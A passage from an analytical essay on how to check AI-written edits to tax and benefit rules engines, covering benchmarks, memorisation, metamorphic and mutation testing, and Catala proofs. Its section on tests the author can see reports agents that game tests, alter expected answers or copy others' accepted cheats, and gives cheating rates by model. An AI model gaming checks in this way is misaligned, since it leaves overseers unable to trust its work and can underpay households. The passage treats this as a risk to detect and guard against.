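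The researchers compared several ways of using a model. In the first, it read the statute and the case and stated the tax directly. In the second, it wrote the statute and the case as a program in Prolog, the logic language used to encode the British Nationality Act, and the program computed the tax. In the third, people had already encoded the statute, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar cases as examples.

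Using Prolog programs allowed the system to decline to answer. If a program failed to run, or ran for more than ten seconds, the system passed the case to a human expert. A stricter version asked the model twice and declined unless the two answers matched.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, states the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, encodes statute and case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
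| GPT-5, encodes both, two runs must agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| o3, encodes statute and case | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, statute encoded by people | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5, statute encoded by people, two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 |

The rows in which the model encodes the statute itself most closely resemble the work of maintaining a rules engine. A program that fails to run does little harm, because somebody notices. Programs that run but give the wrong tax are more worrying, and 13 of GPT-5's 66 answers, a fifth of the total, were of this kind. Requiring two runs to agree reduced that share to 14%, but the system then answered only 36 cases.

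Agreement between different methods may be a better sign that an answer is right. With GPT-4.1, the researchers accepted an answer only when the model's direct answer matched the tax computed from the human encoding. This produced 47 right answers, no wrong ones and 53 refusals. But a method that is wrong about 6% of the time would still get 47 in a row right about one time in twenty.

Jurayj and colleagues also assign dollar costs to errors and refusals. Overstating someone's tax costs the amount overstated. Understating it costs 20% of the gap if the gap exceeds both $5,000 and a tenth of the true tax, and nothing otherwise. A refusal costs $270, the average expense of filing a US tax return. In their results table, GPT-5 with the human encoding cost $15.78 per case in a single run and $29.28 when two runs had to agree, though their discussion attributes the lower figure to the version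 with two runs. The $13.50 difference equals the cost of five more refusals spread over 100 cases, so the three errors that the second run removed had cost nothing under this formula.

In a rules engine, a wrong formula affects every household it covers, month after month, while a refusal takes up a few hours of a programmer's time once. A check that seems not worth using on a single tax return may therefore be worth using on an edit to the engine.

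*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models without giving them a human encoding of the rules. Its 6,232 tasks include the SARA cases, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Models working in Prolog had to write the relevant rules from scratch for each case. On 35 tax calculations chosen for their difficulty, o3 had the best score, 44.4%. With so few cases, the plausible range is about 29% to 60%.

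A prompting technique that helped with one kind of rule could hurt with another. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its score on the tax calculations from 44.4% to 15.2%. An agency with a prompt that works for income limits would have to test it again before using it for, say, residence rules.

Dou and colleagues then looked at the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. Without worked examples, about half of the errors on tax calculations came from recording the facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status. Another 35% came from applying the wrong rule, and the rest from arithmetic or thresholds. In housing law, more than 90% of errors came from applying the wrong rule. Errors about the facts matter less for an edit to a rules engine, which gets its facts from an application form or a database. Applying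 the wrong rule matters as much there as in these tests, and the resulting code can look correct.

### Test cases the models had already seen

SARA has been public since 2020, and models are trained on text from the web, so a model might do well on it by remembering the cases. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from a list that also contained three close paraphrases and "none of the above". The scores were adjusted for guessing and for each model's preference for certain positions in the list, so zero means no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 65% and GPT-4o about 25%.

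The researchers then changed the numbers. In one version they altered amounts and dates in the statute, in another they altered the figures in the cases, and in a third they altered both. These are the percentages of right answers to yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic:

| Model and method | Original | Statute changed | Statute and case changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, answers directly | 99 | 84 | 75 |
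| Gemini 3 Pro, with encoded statute | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1, answers directly | 97 | 84 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1, with encoded statute | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, answers directly | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, with encoded statute | 92 | 91 | 80 |

The models that recognized the old cases best lost the most when the numbers changed, as one would expect if they had relied partly on memory. Some of the loss may also have come from how the researchers altered the cases. They built the false statements from amounts only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax, which are hard to reject without an exact calculation. But that can't explain the fall when only the statute changed.

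Changing the numbers in a statute, as an annual update does, is the closest the SARA experiments come to an amendment. A model that answered directly sometimes got the tax wrong even when given the new law. Answers were much more reliable once the new numbers were in the code. But Kordjamshidi and colleagues had put those numbers into the code themselves, with a model's help and a manual check, and the models in the test translated only the facts of each case. The result is a good reason to keep a rules engine rather than ask a chatbot for the tax due. The experiment did not measure how often a model would make the update correctly, or test whether a model that remembers last year's deduction might write it into this year's code.

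### Results from late 2026

Newer models are far better at writing code that calculates taxes. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had seven of them turn US tax forms for 2025, with their official instructions, into programs. Each box on a form became a separate function, and the complete program had more than 10,000 lines. The researchers tested the programs on returns that accountants had written for a separate benchmark, and counted a return as correct only if all of it was correct.

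The researchers compared three procedures. In the first, the model wrote the program in a single pass. In the second, it ran the program and revised it using the results. The third, which the researchers designed, checked the value in each box against a set of worked returns from OpenTaxSolver and rewrote only the functions that gave a wrong value. The table shows the percentage of returns each program calculated correctly.

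| Model | Single pass | Revises its own program | Repairs box by box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-6 got nearly everything right without repair. For several other models, ordinary revision worked better than the researchers' own method, which helped GPT-5.5 most. The program Fable 5.1 wrote in a single pass got 93.9% of boxes right but only 55% of returns, because one wrong box makes the whole return wrong and its error carries into every box that depends on it. Han and colleagues say they used 51 test returns, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 returns.

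Models that score high on forms may score lower on statutes, because the tax agency's staff have already interpreted the law by the time they write a form, and they put each year's changes into a single document. The worked returns exist because OpenTaxSolver's maintainers had already encoded the 2025 rules. An agency that edits its engine the week a law passes has nobody else's answers to compare with. GPT-6 did not use the worked returns in its single pass, so this objection applies mainly to the models that needed repair.

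One of the generated programs, excerpted in the paper, contains an error that a set of test returns can miss. The excerpt covers the deduction for state and local taxes, which the One Big Beautiful Bill Act capped at $40,000 for 2025. The cap falls by 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. The code has these numbers right, along with the separate ones for married people who file individually. But the Act's measure of income here includes certain foreign earnings that are otherwise exempt. The code uses ordinary adjusted gross income, which leaves them out, and a comment describes the two measures as approximately the same.

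For most people the two income figures are identical. But someone with $500,000 of ordinary adjusted gross income and another $100,000 of exempt foreign earnings has $600,000 of income under the law, so their cap is $40,000 minus 30% of $100,000, or $10,000. The code gives a cap of $40,000. A program with this fault could pass every test return unless one belonged to a high earner with exempt foreign income.

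Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the kind of clause that caused problems in the invented benefit. In 2015, South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium enterprise, a status that affects tax relief, loans and public contracts. A saving provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the addenda, a list of transitional clauses at the end of the amending decree, not in the main text.

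Bae first encoded the rules by hand and made 10,901 comparisons between the results and what listed companies had stated about themselves in their annual reports. The encoding agreed with the companies in 83% to 86% of cases without the saving provision, and in 89% to 90% with it. Publishers of the consolidated decree keep every past addendum at the end of the text, though most have expired. A model given the whole decree would therefore have the saving provision it needs, along with many clauses that no longer apply.

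A missed annual update is much easier to find than a forgotten saving provision. Bae found that applying the previous year's law to 2,000 US tax returns changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them, so someone who checks a handful of ordinary returns will almost certainly notice the error. Forgetting a saving provision affects only the people the provision covers, and an ordinary test case is unlikely to include one of them.

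Four language models also wrote the Korean rules, each using several selections of the legal texts. No selection was best for all four. Giving a model the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded its code against the hand-written encoding than when Bae graded it against the company reports. Part of that gap comes from how the test was built. The gap still points to a problem with grading against one expert's encoding, because a model then scores higher for matching the expert's reading of the law, including any mistakes in it.

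Company reports are an imperfect standard because a firm can be wrong about its legal status. They are useful mainly because the person who wrote the encoding did not write them. One part of the saving provision has two defensible readings, which give different results for 189 of the reports, and 130 of those matched Bae's reading. This is some evidence of how firms understood the clause, but a court could still adopt the other reading.

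### Edits to a working engine

The 2021 tax experiment was the only one in which a model had to edit existing code, and that program was short. In the others, models wrote new code or translated the facts of a case. Writing a provision from scratch is harder in some ways because there is no earlier version to copy, but an edit must not change how the code handles earlier periods or other provisions.

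A maintainer also has to work out what the law now says before changing the code, which the models in these experiments mostly didn't have to do. Bae cites two studies of that step. In the 2025 study, models asked to merge a single amendment into a German statute produced exactly the right text only about half the time. In the 2026 study, a standard search system looking for French tax provisions never found the version in force on the required date. Neither study involved code, but a model that starts from the wrong text can encode it perfectly and still get the law wrong.

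For ordinary software, researchers could ask whether a project's maintainers would merge the model's change, which is closer to what an approver would want to know. Maintainers may reject a change because it is untidy or hard to maintain, so a rejected change is not always faulty. They also usually decide what their software is supposed to do, which the maintainers of a benefits engine cannot do.

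Resemblance to the code that maintainers released is a bad guide for judging a model's edits too, though it would be easy to measure. In the invented benefit, starting the new income limit on 1 October 2025 instead of 1 October 2026 changes a single character, but some households lose money a year early. Renaming a variable throughout the program changes hundreds of characters without affecting any payments.

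A better experiment would use the history of a public engine such as OpenFisca, which records how its maintainers changed the code as the law changed. Researchers could restore the engine to the day before one of those changes, give a model the amending law and the whole program, and ask for an edit. They would then run the model's version and the maintainers' version on thousands of invented households, including many on either side of each date and income limit and many covered by saving provisions. Wherever the two versions gave different results, a lawyer would decide which was right, because the maintainers could have made the mistake. The law would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might remember the published edit.

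## Checking an edit by running it

When two versions of an engine give a household different amounts, someone has to determine which is right. A tester can't tell whether a benefit amount is correct just by looking at it, as they could with a sorted list, so they need an oracle, usually a person who reads the law and works out the case by hand. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting that answer the oracle problem.

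The arithmetic in the invented benefit is easy, but the saving provision can still raise a hard question. For example, the agency might approve a household with an income of $1,900 on 28 September but first pay it on 3 October. Before writing the expected result, a tester has to decide whether the household was already receiving the benefit on 1 October. That is a legal question, and $180 a month depends on the answer. If the tester gets it wrong, correct code will fail the test.

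Most cases are clearer. The table shows what four households get in November 2026 under the old code, the faulty edit that only lowered the limit, and the edit that implemented the whole amendment.

| Household | Old code | Faulty edit | Correct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant, income $1,700 | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| New applicant, income $1,900 | $180 | $0 | $0 |
| On the benefit since June, not yet reviewed, income $1,900 | $180 | $0 | $180 |
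| On the benefit since June, reviewed in October, income $1,900 | $180 | $0 | $0 |

The two edits give different results only for the unreviewed household, so a test can reveal the missing saving provision only if it includes a household like that one.

### Stored cases and official examples

Regression tests take the least work because the answers already exist. Stored cases from before October 2026 pass under both edits, which confirms that neither changed the results for earlier months. A stored case for a later month, with an income of $1,900 and an expected payment of $180, fails under the faulty edit. But the reviewer knows that the limit has just gone down, so the failure looks like the amendment working, and the natural response is to change the stored answer to $0. The case doesn't record whether the household was already on the benefit, so the reviewer can't tell from it which answer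 is right.

Regression tests are better at finding side effects. If the school meals scheme uses the same income limit, a stored case about meals will fail, though nobody had reason to expect it. A reviewer gets more out of these tests by listing beforehand which answers the amendment should change. Any other failure needs an explanation, and so does any listed answer that stays the same.

Worked examples in official guidance give new answers to check against, and they reflect the agency's own reading of the law. Guidance on the invented amendment would expose the fault if it included an example of a current recipient with an income between the two limits. An example of a recipient earning $1,500 would explain the saving provision to a caseworker just as well, but it would not expose the fault, because that household gets $300 under either limit. Guidance can also arrive late, as USDA's SNAP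 memo did.

### A second engine

A tester doesn't need prepared answers if another team has encoded the same law. The tester runs thousands of invented households through both engines and looks into the cases where the results differ. A lawyer still has to decide which engine is wrong in each of those cases, but can review a few dozen households instead of thousands.

This comparison would expose the missing saving provision if the other team had encoded it and the invented households included current recipients with incomes between $1,800 and $2,000. The tester would also have to supply the date of each household's last review. If the faulty engine has no input for that date, the difference between the two engines' inputs also suggests that a rule may be missing.

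Agreement between the two engines is stronger evidence when the teams work more independently. If each team has a 10% chance of overlooking the saving provision, and the chances are independent, both will overlook it 1% of the time. If both worked from the same summary of the amendment, and it left the provision out, both will make the same mistake. This could also happen if both used the same model. When the second engine is public, a model may find the other team's update online and adapt it, and the results will then match whether or not the update is right. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it was not supposed to have.

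Many rules have no second engine to compare against. Tax engines have commercial and volunteer alternatives, but a state's own benefit options may be coded in only one engine.

### The whole caseload

An agency can also run its old and new code on everyone it pays and compare the results. Suppose the invented benefit has 100,000 recipients, of whom 4,000 have incomes above $1,800 and up to $2,000, averaging $1,900. The faulty edit stops payments to all 4,000 on 1 October, and they lose $720,000 in the first month. The correct edit changes no payments that day, then stops payments to about 333 of them a month if reviews are spread evenly through the year.

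Before the run, the reviewer should therefore write down the prediction that no recipient will lose anything on 1 October. Without that prediction, a reviewer who sees 4,000 households losing the benefit may find the result plausible, since the legislature lowered the limit to remove households like these. The number may even match the government's cost estimate, because after a full year both versions will have removed the same 4,000.

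The comparison has to use the agency's own records, which show who was on the benefit on 30 September and when each household last had a review. The survey data economists use to cost a reform seldom include review dates, so they would not show the saving provision's effect. But the agency's caseload includes only current recipients, so an edit that wrongly gave new applicants the old limit would go unnoticed. Adding a few months of applications, including refused ones, would fill this gap.

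This test compares the results of the old and new versions, so nobody needs to know the correct amount for every household. That is its main advantage over stored cases, but it can't find a mistake that both versions share. It is good at finding faults that affect many people but poor at finding one that affects a type of household the agency hasn't seen before.

### Relations between answers

A tester who doesn't know what one person should owe may still know how two people's answers should compare. This required comparison is called a metamorphic relation. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two taxpayers who are identical except that one is blind. The blind taxpayer gets a larger deduction, so they must not owe more than the other. If a program calculates a higher tax for the blind taxpayer, the tester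 has found a fault without working out the correct tax for either.

The relations used to check an edit need checking too. The paper's formula for blindness requires a blind taxpayer to owe strictly less than an otherwise identical sighted taxpayer, so a correct program violates it whenever both owe nothing. Another relation in the paper is that a higher income never means a lower tax. This holds for the tax brackets but not once a program includes the Earned Income Tax Credit, because the lowest earners get a larger credit as they earn more, and the total they owe falls.

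A true relation may also be too weak. A program that taxed all income at a flat 12% would charge someone with $20,000 of taxable income $2,400 instead of $2,168, but people with higher incomes would still owe more. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare rates of change across three incomes. Their example is the boundary at $40,525 where, for a single person in 2021, the rate on additional income rose from 12% to 22%. The test takes taxable incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000 and works out how fast tax rises from the lowest income to each of the others:

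```
R1 = (tax at 40,525 - tax at 35,000) / 5,525
   = 663 / 5,525         = 0.12

R2 = (tax at 48,000 - tax at 35,000) / 13,000
   = 2,307.50 / 13,000   = 0.1775
```

The program passes if the rate R2 is higher than the rate R1. A flat tax fails because the two rates are equal. But the test checks only that the rate goes up somewhere, so some wrong programs also pass.

| Program | R1 | R2 | Result | Tax at $48,000 |
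|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at $40,525 (correct) | 0.12 | 0.1775 | passes | correct |
| Flat 12% | 0.12 | 0.12 | fails | $548.50 too low |
| Boundary at $42,000 | 0.12 | 0.166 | passes | $147.50 too low |
| Boundary at $38,000 | 0.166 | 0.197 | passes | $252.50 too high |

Any boundary between $35,000 and $48,000 passes this test. Closer incomes, such as $40,425, $40,525 and $40,625, make a much stricter test. Both misplaced boundaries then fail, because a program with either one applies a single rate to all three incomes. But the tester has to read the correct boundary from the law, because a test centred on a misread boundary of $42,000 would pass code with the same error.

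The paper also prints a more elaborate relation involving the tax bills of four taxpayers. Two have the same income, and the other two have different higher incomes within the 12% bracket. The relation calculates the rate at which tax rises from the shared income to each higher income, and requires the two rates to differ by less than 0.12. A flat tax satisfies this relation, although the paper says the relation rejects one. Under a flat 12% tax, both rates are 0.12, so they differ by zero, and a flat 50% tax would also pass. The mistake probably didn't affect the experiments, because the system's test writer worked from plain English descriptions rather than the formula. But it shows that someone should try a proposed relation on a program known to be wrong before relying on it.

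For the invented benefit, several relations that sound sensible don't detect the faulty edit. Under either edit, a higher income never brings a higher payment. A current recipient also never gets less than a new applicant with the same income, since the faulty edit gives both of them nothing. A relation that does detect the fault compares payments across time. If a household's circumstances stay the same and nobody has reviewed its case, its October payment must equal its September payment. Under the faulty edit, the payment falls from $180 in September to $0 in October. Whoever writes this relation has to know about the saving provision but doesn't have to work out any amounts.

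### Synedrion

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built these relations into Synedrion, a team of five language-model agents. One reads the tax agency's publications and writes the rates and thresholds into a data file, along with a specification of every function the program needs. Two others write Python functions that take their numbers from the file, and a fourth, the senior coder, reviews them. The last agent tests the result by picking sets of three inputs and checking whether the answer changes in proportion to the input, changes at a faster rate past a threshold, or stops changing once a cap applies. When a check fails, the tester sends the inputs and outputs to the senior coder, which repairs the function.

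One of the failures the tester found concerned a US education credit worth 100% of the first $2,000 of expenses and 25% of the next $2,000. The program calculated taxes of $7,400, $6,200 and $5,000 for expenses of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. The tester correctly reported that the credit should have grown more slowly after $2,000. It did not mention that tax fell by $1.20 for each additional dollar of expenses, although the credit is never worth more than $1 per dollar.

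The researchers tried Synedrion on six tasks, from simple brackets to payments from pensions and retirement accounts. They generated ten programs for each setup and counted how many test cases each program got right. The table shows the percentage of test cases that the worst of the ten got right on the retirement task, the hardest of the six.

| Setup | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
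| One model, reasoning step by step | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Team without the tester | 45 | 72 | 78 |
| Team with relations between two cases | 55 | 83 | 86 |
| Team with rates of change | 69 | 88 | 93 |

The team raised Claude 3.5's score by 63 points before any metamorphic testing, and the tests added another 15. The paper credits much of the first gain to the agent that reads the law, but its comparison adds that agent and the senior coder at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Testing also increased the text the models processed on the retirement task, from about 111,000 tokens (word fragments) to 450,000.

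The researchers still needed an oracle to score the programs, so they wrote ten reference functions by hand for the 2021 tax year. They tested these heavily around the thresholds and compared some results with OpenTaxSolver, but acknowledge that the reference may contain errors. A solver then generated the test cases by finding inputs that reach each branch of the reference code. If the researchers had left out an exception, no branch would represent it, and a program that also left it out would still receive a perfect score.

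The relations above can miss wrong dollar amounts, as a sample of the data file in the final version of Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues' paper shows. The sample has the tax brackets for 2021 but the 2020 figures for a single person's standard deduction ($12,400) and the extra deduction for blindness ($1,650). The correct 2021 amounts were $12,550 and $1,700. This may be only a slip in an illustration, but a program that used the file would still give blind people a larger deduction and raise the rate at the right taxable income. It would therefore pass all the relations while charging most single people in the 12% bracket $18 too much.

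All the models in these experiments date from 2024 and are far weaker than GPT-6, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agency would see today. Testing may help less with a model that makes fewer mistakes, or it may help as much with the kinds of mistake that remain. Synedrion also wrote new programs rather than editing old ones. With an edit, a tester can also check a relation between the old version's output and the new version's, such as that September's payment must match October's.

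### Measuring what the tests cover

All of these methods can leave out a clause, so a reviewer needs a way to judge how thorough a set of tests is. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. For the faulty edit, two new applicants in November, with incomes of $1,700 and $1,900, are enough to run both branches of the benefit formula. Coverage is then complete even though the saving provision is missing, because coverage counts only code that has been written.

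It makes more sense to measure how much of the legal text the tests cover. The invented amendment contains a new limit, a start date, an exception for current recipients and an end to that exception at the next review. For each of these, the tests should include two households that differ only in that respect and get different results. Listing the provisions takes a few minutes for a short amendment, and a model could draft the list for a long one. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a car's security software. One agent lists the checkable rules in a requirements document and sets aside vague or contradictory passages, and another compares the code with the list without running the code.

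The researchers found 75 problems in 222 items of requirements text and a serious bug in code that had already passed its tests. The agent's list of rules varied between runs even at the model's most consistent setting, so they merged the results of up to three runs. They did not measure how many rules the agent missed, which is the figure a benefit agency would most want, because a rule missing from the list is also missing from the tests.

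Mutation analysis measures how well tests catch errors. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and counts how many the tests catch. For example, the invented benefit might have three tests: a new applicant with $1,700 in November should get $240, a new applicant with $1,900 in November should get nothing, and a household with $1,900 in September should get $180.

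| Fault planted in the correct edit | Do the three tests catch it? | Case that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,080 instead of $1,800 | yes | |
| New limit starts on 10 January 2026 | yes | |
| Nothing paid at exactly the limit | no | New applicant with $1,800 in November, who should get $210 |
| No saving provision | no | Unreviewed recipient with $1,900 in November, who should get $180 |
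| Saving provision never ends | no | Recipient reviewed in October, with $1,900 in November, who should get nothing |

The tests catch two out of five faults, and the faults they miss show which test cases to add. Some mutants are harmless. For example, if the engine looks up the limit on the first of each month, moving the start date from 1 October to 15 September changes no payment, so no test can or should catch it. A person has to identify harmless mutants and leave them out of the count.

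A tester can plant the faults in the law instead of the code. The tester deletes the sentence about current recipients, has a model encode the shortened amendment, and runs the tests on the result. If the tests pass, they don't cover that sentence. The experiment also checks the model that drafts the edits. If the model produces the same single line of code with and without the sentence, it has ignored the sentence, and the tester learns this without knowing the correct payment for anyone. Zhou and colleagues suggest a version of this for their rule-listing agent but haven't tried it. Some sentences in a statute don't affect the code, and a model's drafts can vary for no reason, so an agency would have to repeat the experiment and have someone review the differences.

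### Tests that the author of the edit can see

Tests are a less reliable check on an edit once whoever wrote the edit can see them. Without any dishonesty, a person or a model may revise the code until every test passes and stop there, leaving errors in the clauses the tests don't cover. A model may also write code that fits the tests instead of the law, such as a line that returns $180 for the exact household in the test, or it may change the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking when it is deliberate.

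An amendment creates unusually good conditions for reward hacking, in which a model writes code just to pass the tests, because code that follows the new law will fail any stored test that is out of date. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied almost the same situation. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test, but they could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

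Telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted made them much more likely to cheat. When Vaid included that sentence in the instructions of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated. In another group of 68, whose instructions left it out, 4 cheated. The agents in this group belonged to a team but had no earlier work to look at. All of the agents in both groups ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. An agency that tells a model to keep working until all the tests pass gives it much the same message.

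Agents were more likely to cheat after seeing that another agent had cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In another of the experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the shared record, usually with the rejection beside it. A rules engine also keeps a record of past edits, and a model that searches it for precedents will find any special case that somebody once let through. Unlike the OpenAI models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were short programming puzzles, and nobody has repeated the experiments with tax or benefit code.

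Rates of cheating vary widely between current models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that models can't train on them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. If those rates applied to an agency that made 200 edits a year, between one or two and about 125 of the edits would involve some cheating. The rates may not apply, because Gray Swan's measure includes other shortcuts, such as deleting a file another team was using when asked to free up disk space.

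An agency could find out how its own model behaves by leaving a wrong answer among the stored tests during a trial. The model passes if it reports that the answer is wrong, and fails if it changes the code to match the answer or corrects the test without saying so. The agency can detect either failure without reading through the model's work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses this principle to measure cheating on general computing tasks, with detectable shortcuts built into each task. A model that can tell it is on trial might behave better than usual, so the planted answer should look like an ordinary one left over from last year.

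The most dependable remedy is to have someone other than the author of the edit write some of the tests, and to keep those tests hidden from the author. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that maintains a public tax and benefit engine, already assigns the tests and the rules to different writers. The test writer should work from the amendment and not the proposed edit, since someone who has read the code tends to test what it does rather than what the amendment requires. The agency should store the tests where the model can't read or change them, and run them after the model submits its work.

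Visible tests are still useful, because a model needs something to run while it drafts. If an edit passes every visible test but only 80% of the withheld ones, the model has probably fitted the code to the visible tests. The agency should then tell the model which clause of the law the edit got wrong, so that it rereads the law, but should not reveal the test household or the expected amount. Revealing those turns a withheld test into a visible one, and after a few rounds of that the agency will need new tests.

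Withheld tests can share the edit's mistake if their writer used the same incomplete summary of the law, or the same model. They also check only the households that someone thought of, so some researchers try to prove that an encoding is right for every possible case. For a short amendment, though, independent tests don't take long to write. The three original cases for the invented benefit and the three from the mutation table would catch all five planted faults, and a person working from the amendment could work out the six answers in an afternoon.

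## Checking an edit by proof

Blain (2026), in *Ironproof*, uses a small COBOL program that picks a tax rate by income to show what a proof can add to tests. The program applies 24% to incomes above $100,525 and up to $191,950, and 32% to anything higher. Blain wrote a Python translation by hand with a deliberate mistake, using "less than" where the original has "at most". Tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 give the same tax in both versions, but someone with an income of exactly $191,950 owes $46,068 under the original and $61,424 under the translation.

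A solver can find that income without anyone guessing it. It treats the income as an unknown and the two programs as formulas, then searches for a value at which their results differ. It returns any such value as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the programs agree for every income, which no number of tests could establish.

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, the precise statement of what the code must do. In Blain's example, the specification is that the new program must compute the same tax as the old one. If the old program had the wrong rate, a translation with the same wrong rate would pass. For an amendment, someone has to write a new specification from the legal text, and that person can overlook a clause as easily as the author of the edit.

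### General rules and exceptions in Catala

Some requirements apply to any statute, so nobody has to write them again for each amendment. For example, a rule should cover every case, and two rules shouldn't produce conflicting results for the same case. Catala checks both whenever a program runs.

The checks come from default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception displaces it. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky argued that a version of this logic with priorities between rules suits statutes best, and Merigoux and colleagues built the language on her idea. Each value in a Catala program has a general rule, which may have a condition, and any number of exceptions. An exception can have exceptions of its own. The result depends on how many exceptions apply to the case:

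| Exceptions that apply | Does the general rule's condition hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The general rule's value |
| None | No | Error: no rule covers the case |
| One | Either | The exception's value |
| Two or more | Either | Error: the rules conflict |

The programmer has to state in the code which of two exceptions takes priority. Otherwise, the program stops with an error when both apply, even if they would give the same amount.

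In Catala, the amended limit for the invented benefit would be a general rule of $1,800 with an exception of $2,000 for current recipients who haven't yet had a review. If a model wrote these as two rules without making one an exception to the other, they would conflict, so the program would stop at the first unreviewed recipient and someone would fix it. But if the model left out the saving provision altogether, the general rule would apply to everyone, and the program would run without an error but pay some recipients the wrong amount.

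Catala's compiler, which translates Catala code into an ordinary programming language, could also introduce mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues proved that the riskiest translation step, which turns rules and exceptions into ordinary functions and error handling, is correct. They used F*, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem is roughly that if a Catala expression has a value, its translation has the same value. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines. While working on it, the team discovered that the theorem it first tried to prove was false and had to be restated.

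The compiler that people used did not run the proved code, because the proof left out some features of the language. The team compared the two versions of the step, about 100 lines each, by reading them side by side. Even a complete proof of the compiler would only show that the Python does what the Catala code does, so if the Catala code contains last year's rent deduction, the Python will too.

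The team made its best-known discovery about French benefits by reading code. They encoded the family benefits in Catala and compared the results with the state's official online simulator, which agreed in every case they tried. The simulator did not handle children in the care of social services, so they opened its source code, which was part of OpenFisca. The code applied an income cap to families with one child in the overseas territories, although article L755-12 of the Social Security Code exempts them. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the error. The team knew about the exemption from encoding the law, but they used no proof or solver to find the error, and their comparison with the simulator had not revealed it.

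### Test cases that a solver generates

A conflict in a Catala program stays hidden until someone runs the program on a case that triggers it. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that searches for those cases. Its example is an invented income tax with a rate of 20%, reduced to 10% for incomes up to $10,000 and to 15% for households with three or more children.

CUTECat starts with an arbitrary household, here one with no income and no children, and runs the program on it. It records each condition that affected the result, such as "income is at most $10,000". Then it reverses one of them and asks a solver for a household that fits the new combination. It repeats this until no new combination is left. For the invented tax, this takes four households:

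| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10%, tax of $0 |
| $0 | 3 | Conflict between 10% and 15% |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20%, tax of $2,000 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15%, tax of $1,500 |

The conflict is in the law, which doesn't give a rate for large families on low incomes. Goutagny and colleagues say lawyers have to settle it. A model responding to the error can remove it by ranking one exception above the other, and the tests will then pass without anyone asking a lawyer.

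CUTECat took 6 hours and 37 minutes on a desktop computer to generate 186,390 test cases for the Catala encoding of French housing benefits for renters. It found one real conflict. The rules have one provision for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single room, but they don't specify what happens to someone who shares a single room. Merigoux had already noticed this while encoding the law by hand. The authorities thought the case unlikely and never said which provision applies.

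The researchers also planted 20 faults in the housing code, and CUTECat found all of them, taking about half a second each on average. But each planted fault either left some case without a rule or made two exceptions apply at once. CUTECat would not report a wrong amount, because the program still produces an answer. It also would not report a missing exception if the general rule applies instead, as happens when a model omits a saving provision.

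Someone still has to know the right answer for each generated household. Reviewing 186,390 households at a minute each would take about 3,100 hours. An agency could instead run the old and new code on these households, as with its caseload, and review only those whose payments change. It should generate the households from both versions of the code, and preferably from the specification too. Neither the old code nor the faulty edit to the invented benefit uses the date of the last review, so nothing in either version would lead CUTECat to vary that date.

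Some of the cases the tool generates are impossible. In the housing run, some households lived overseas in housing zone 3, but as far as the researchers knew, every overseas territory is in zone 2. A programmer can tell the tool to skip such combinations. That saves time, but a mistaken instruction would exclude real people's cases from the check.

### Households the amendment leaves alone

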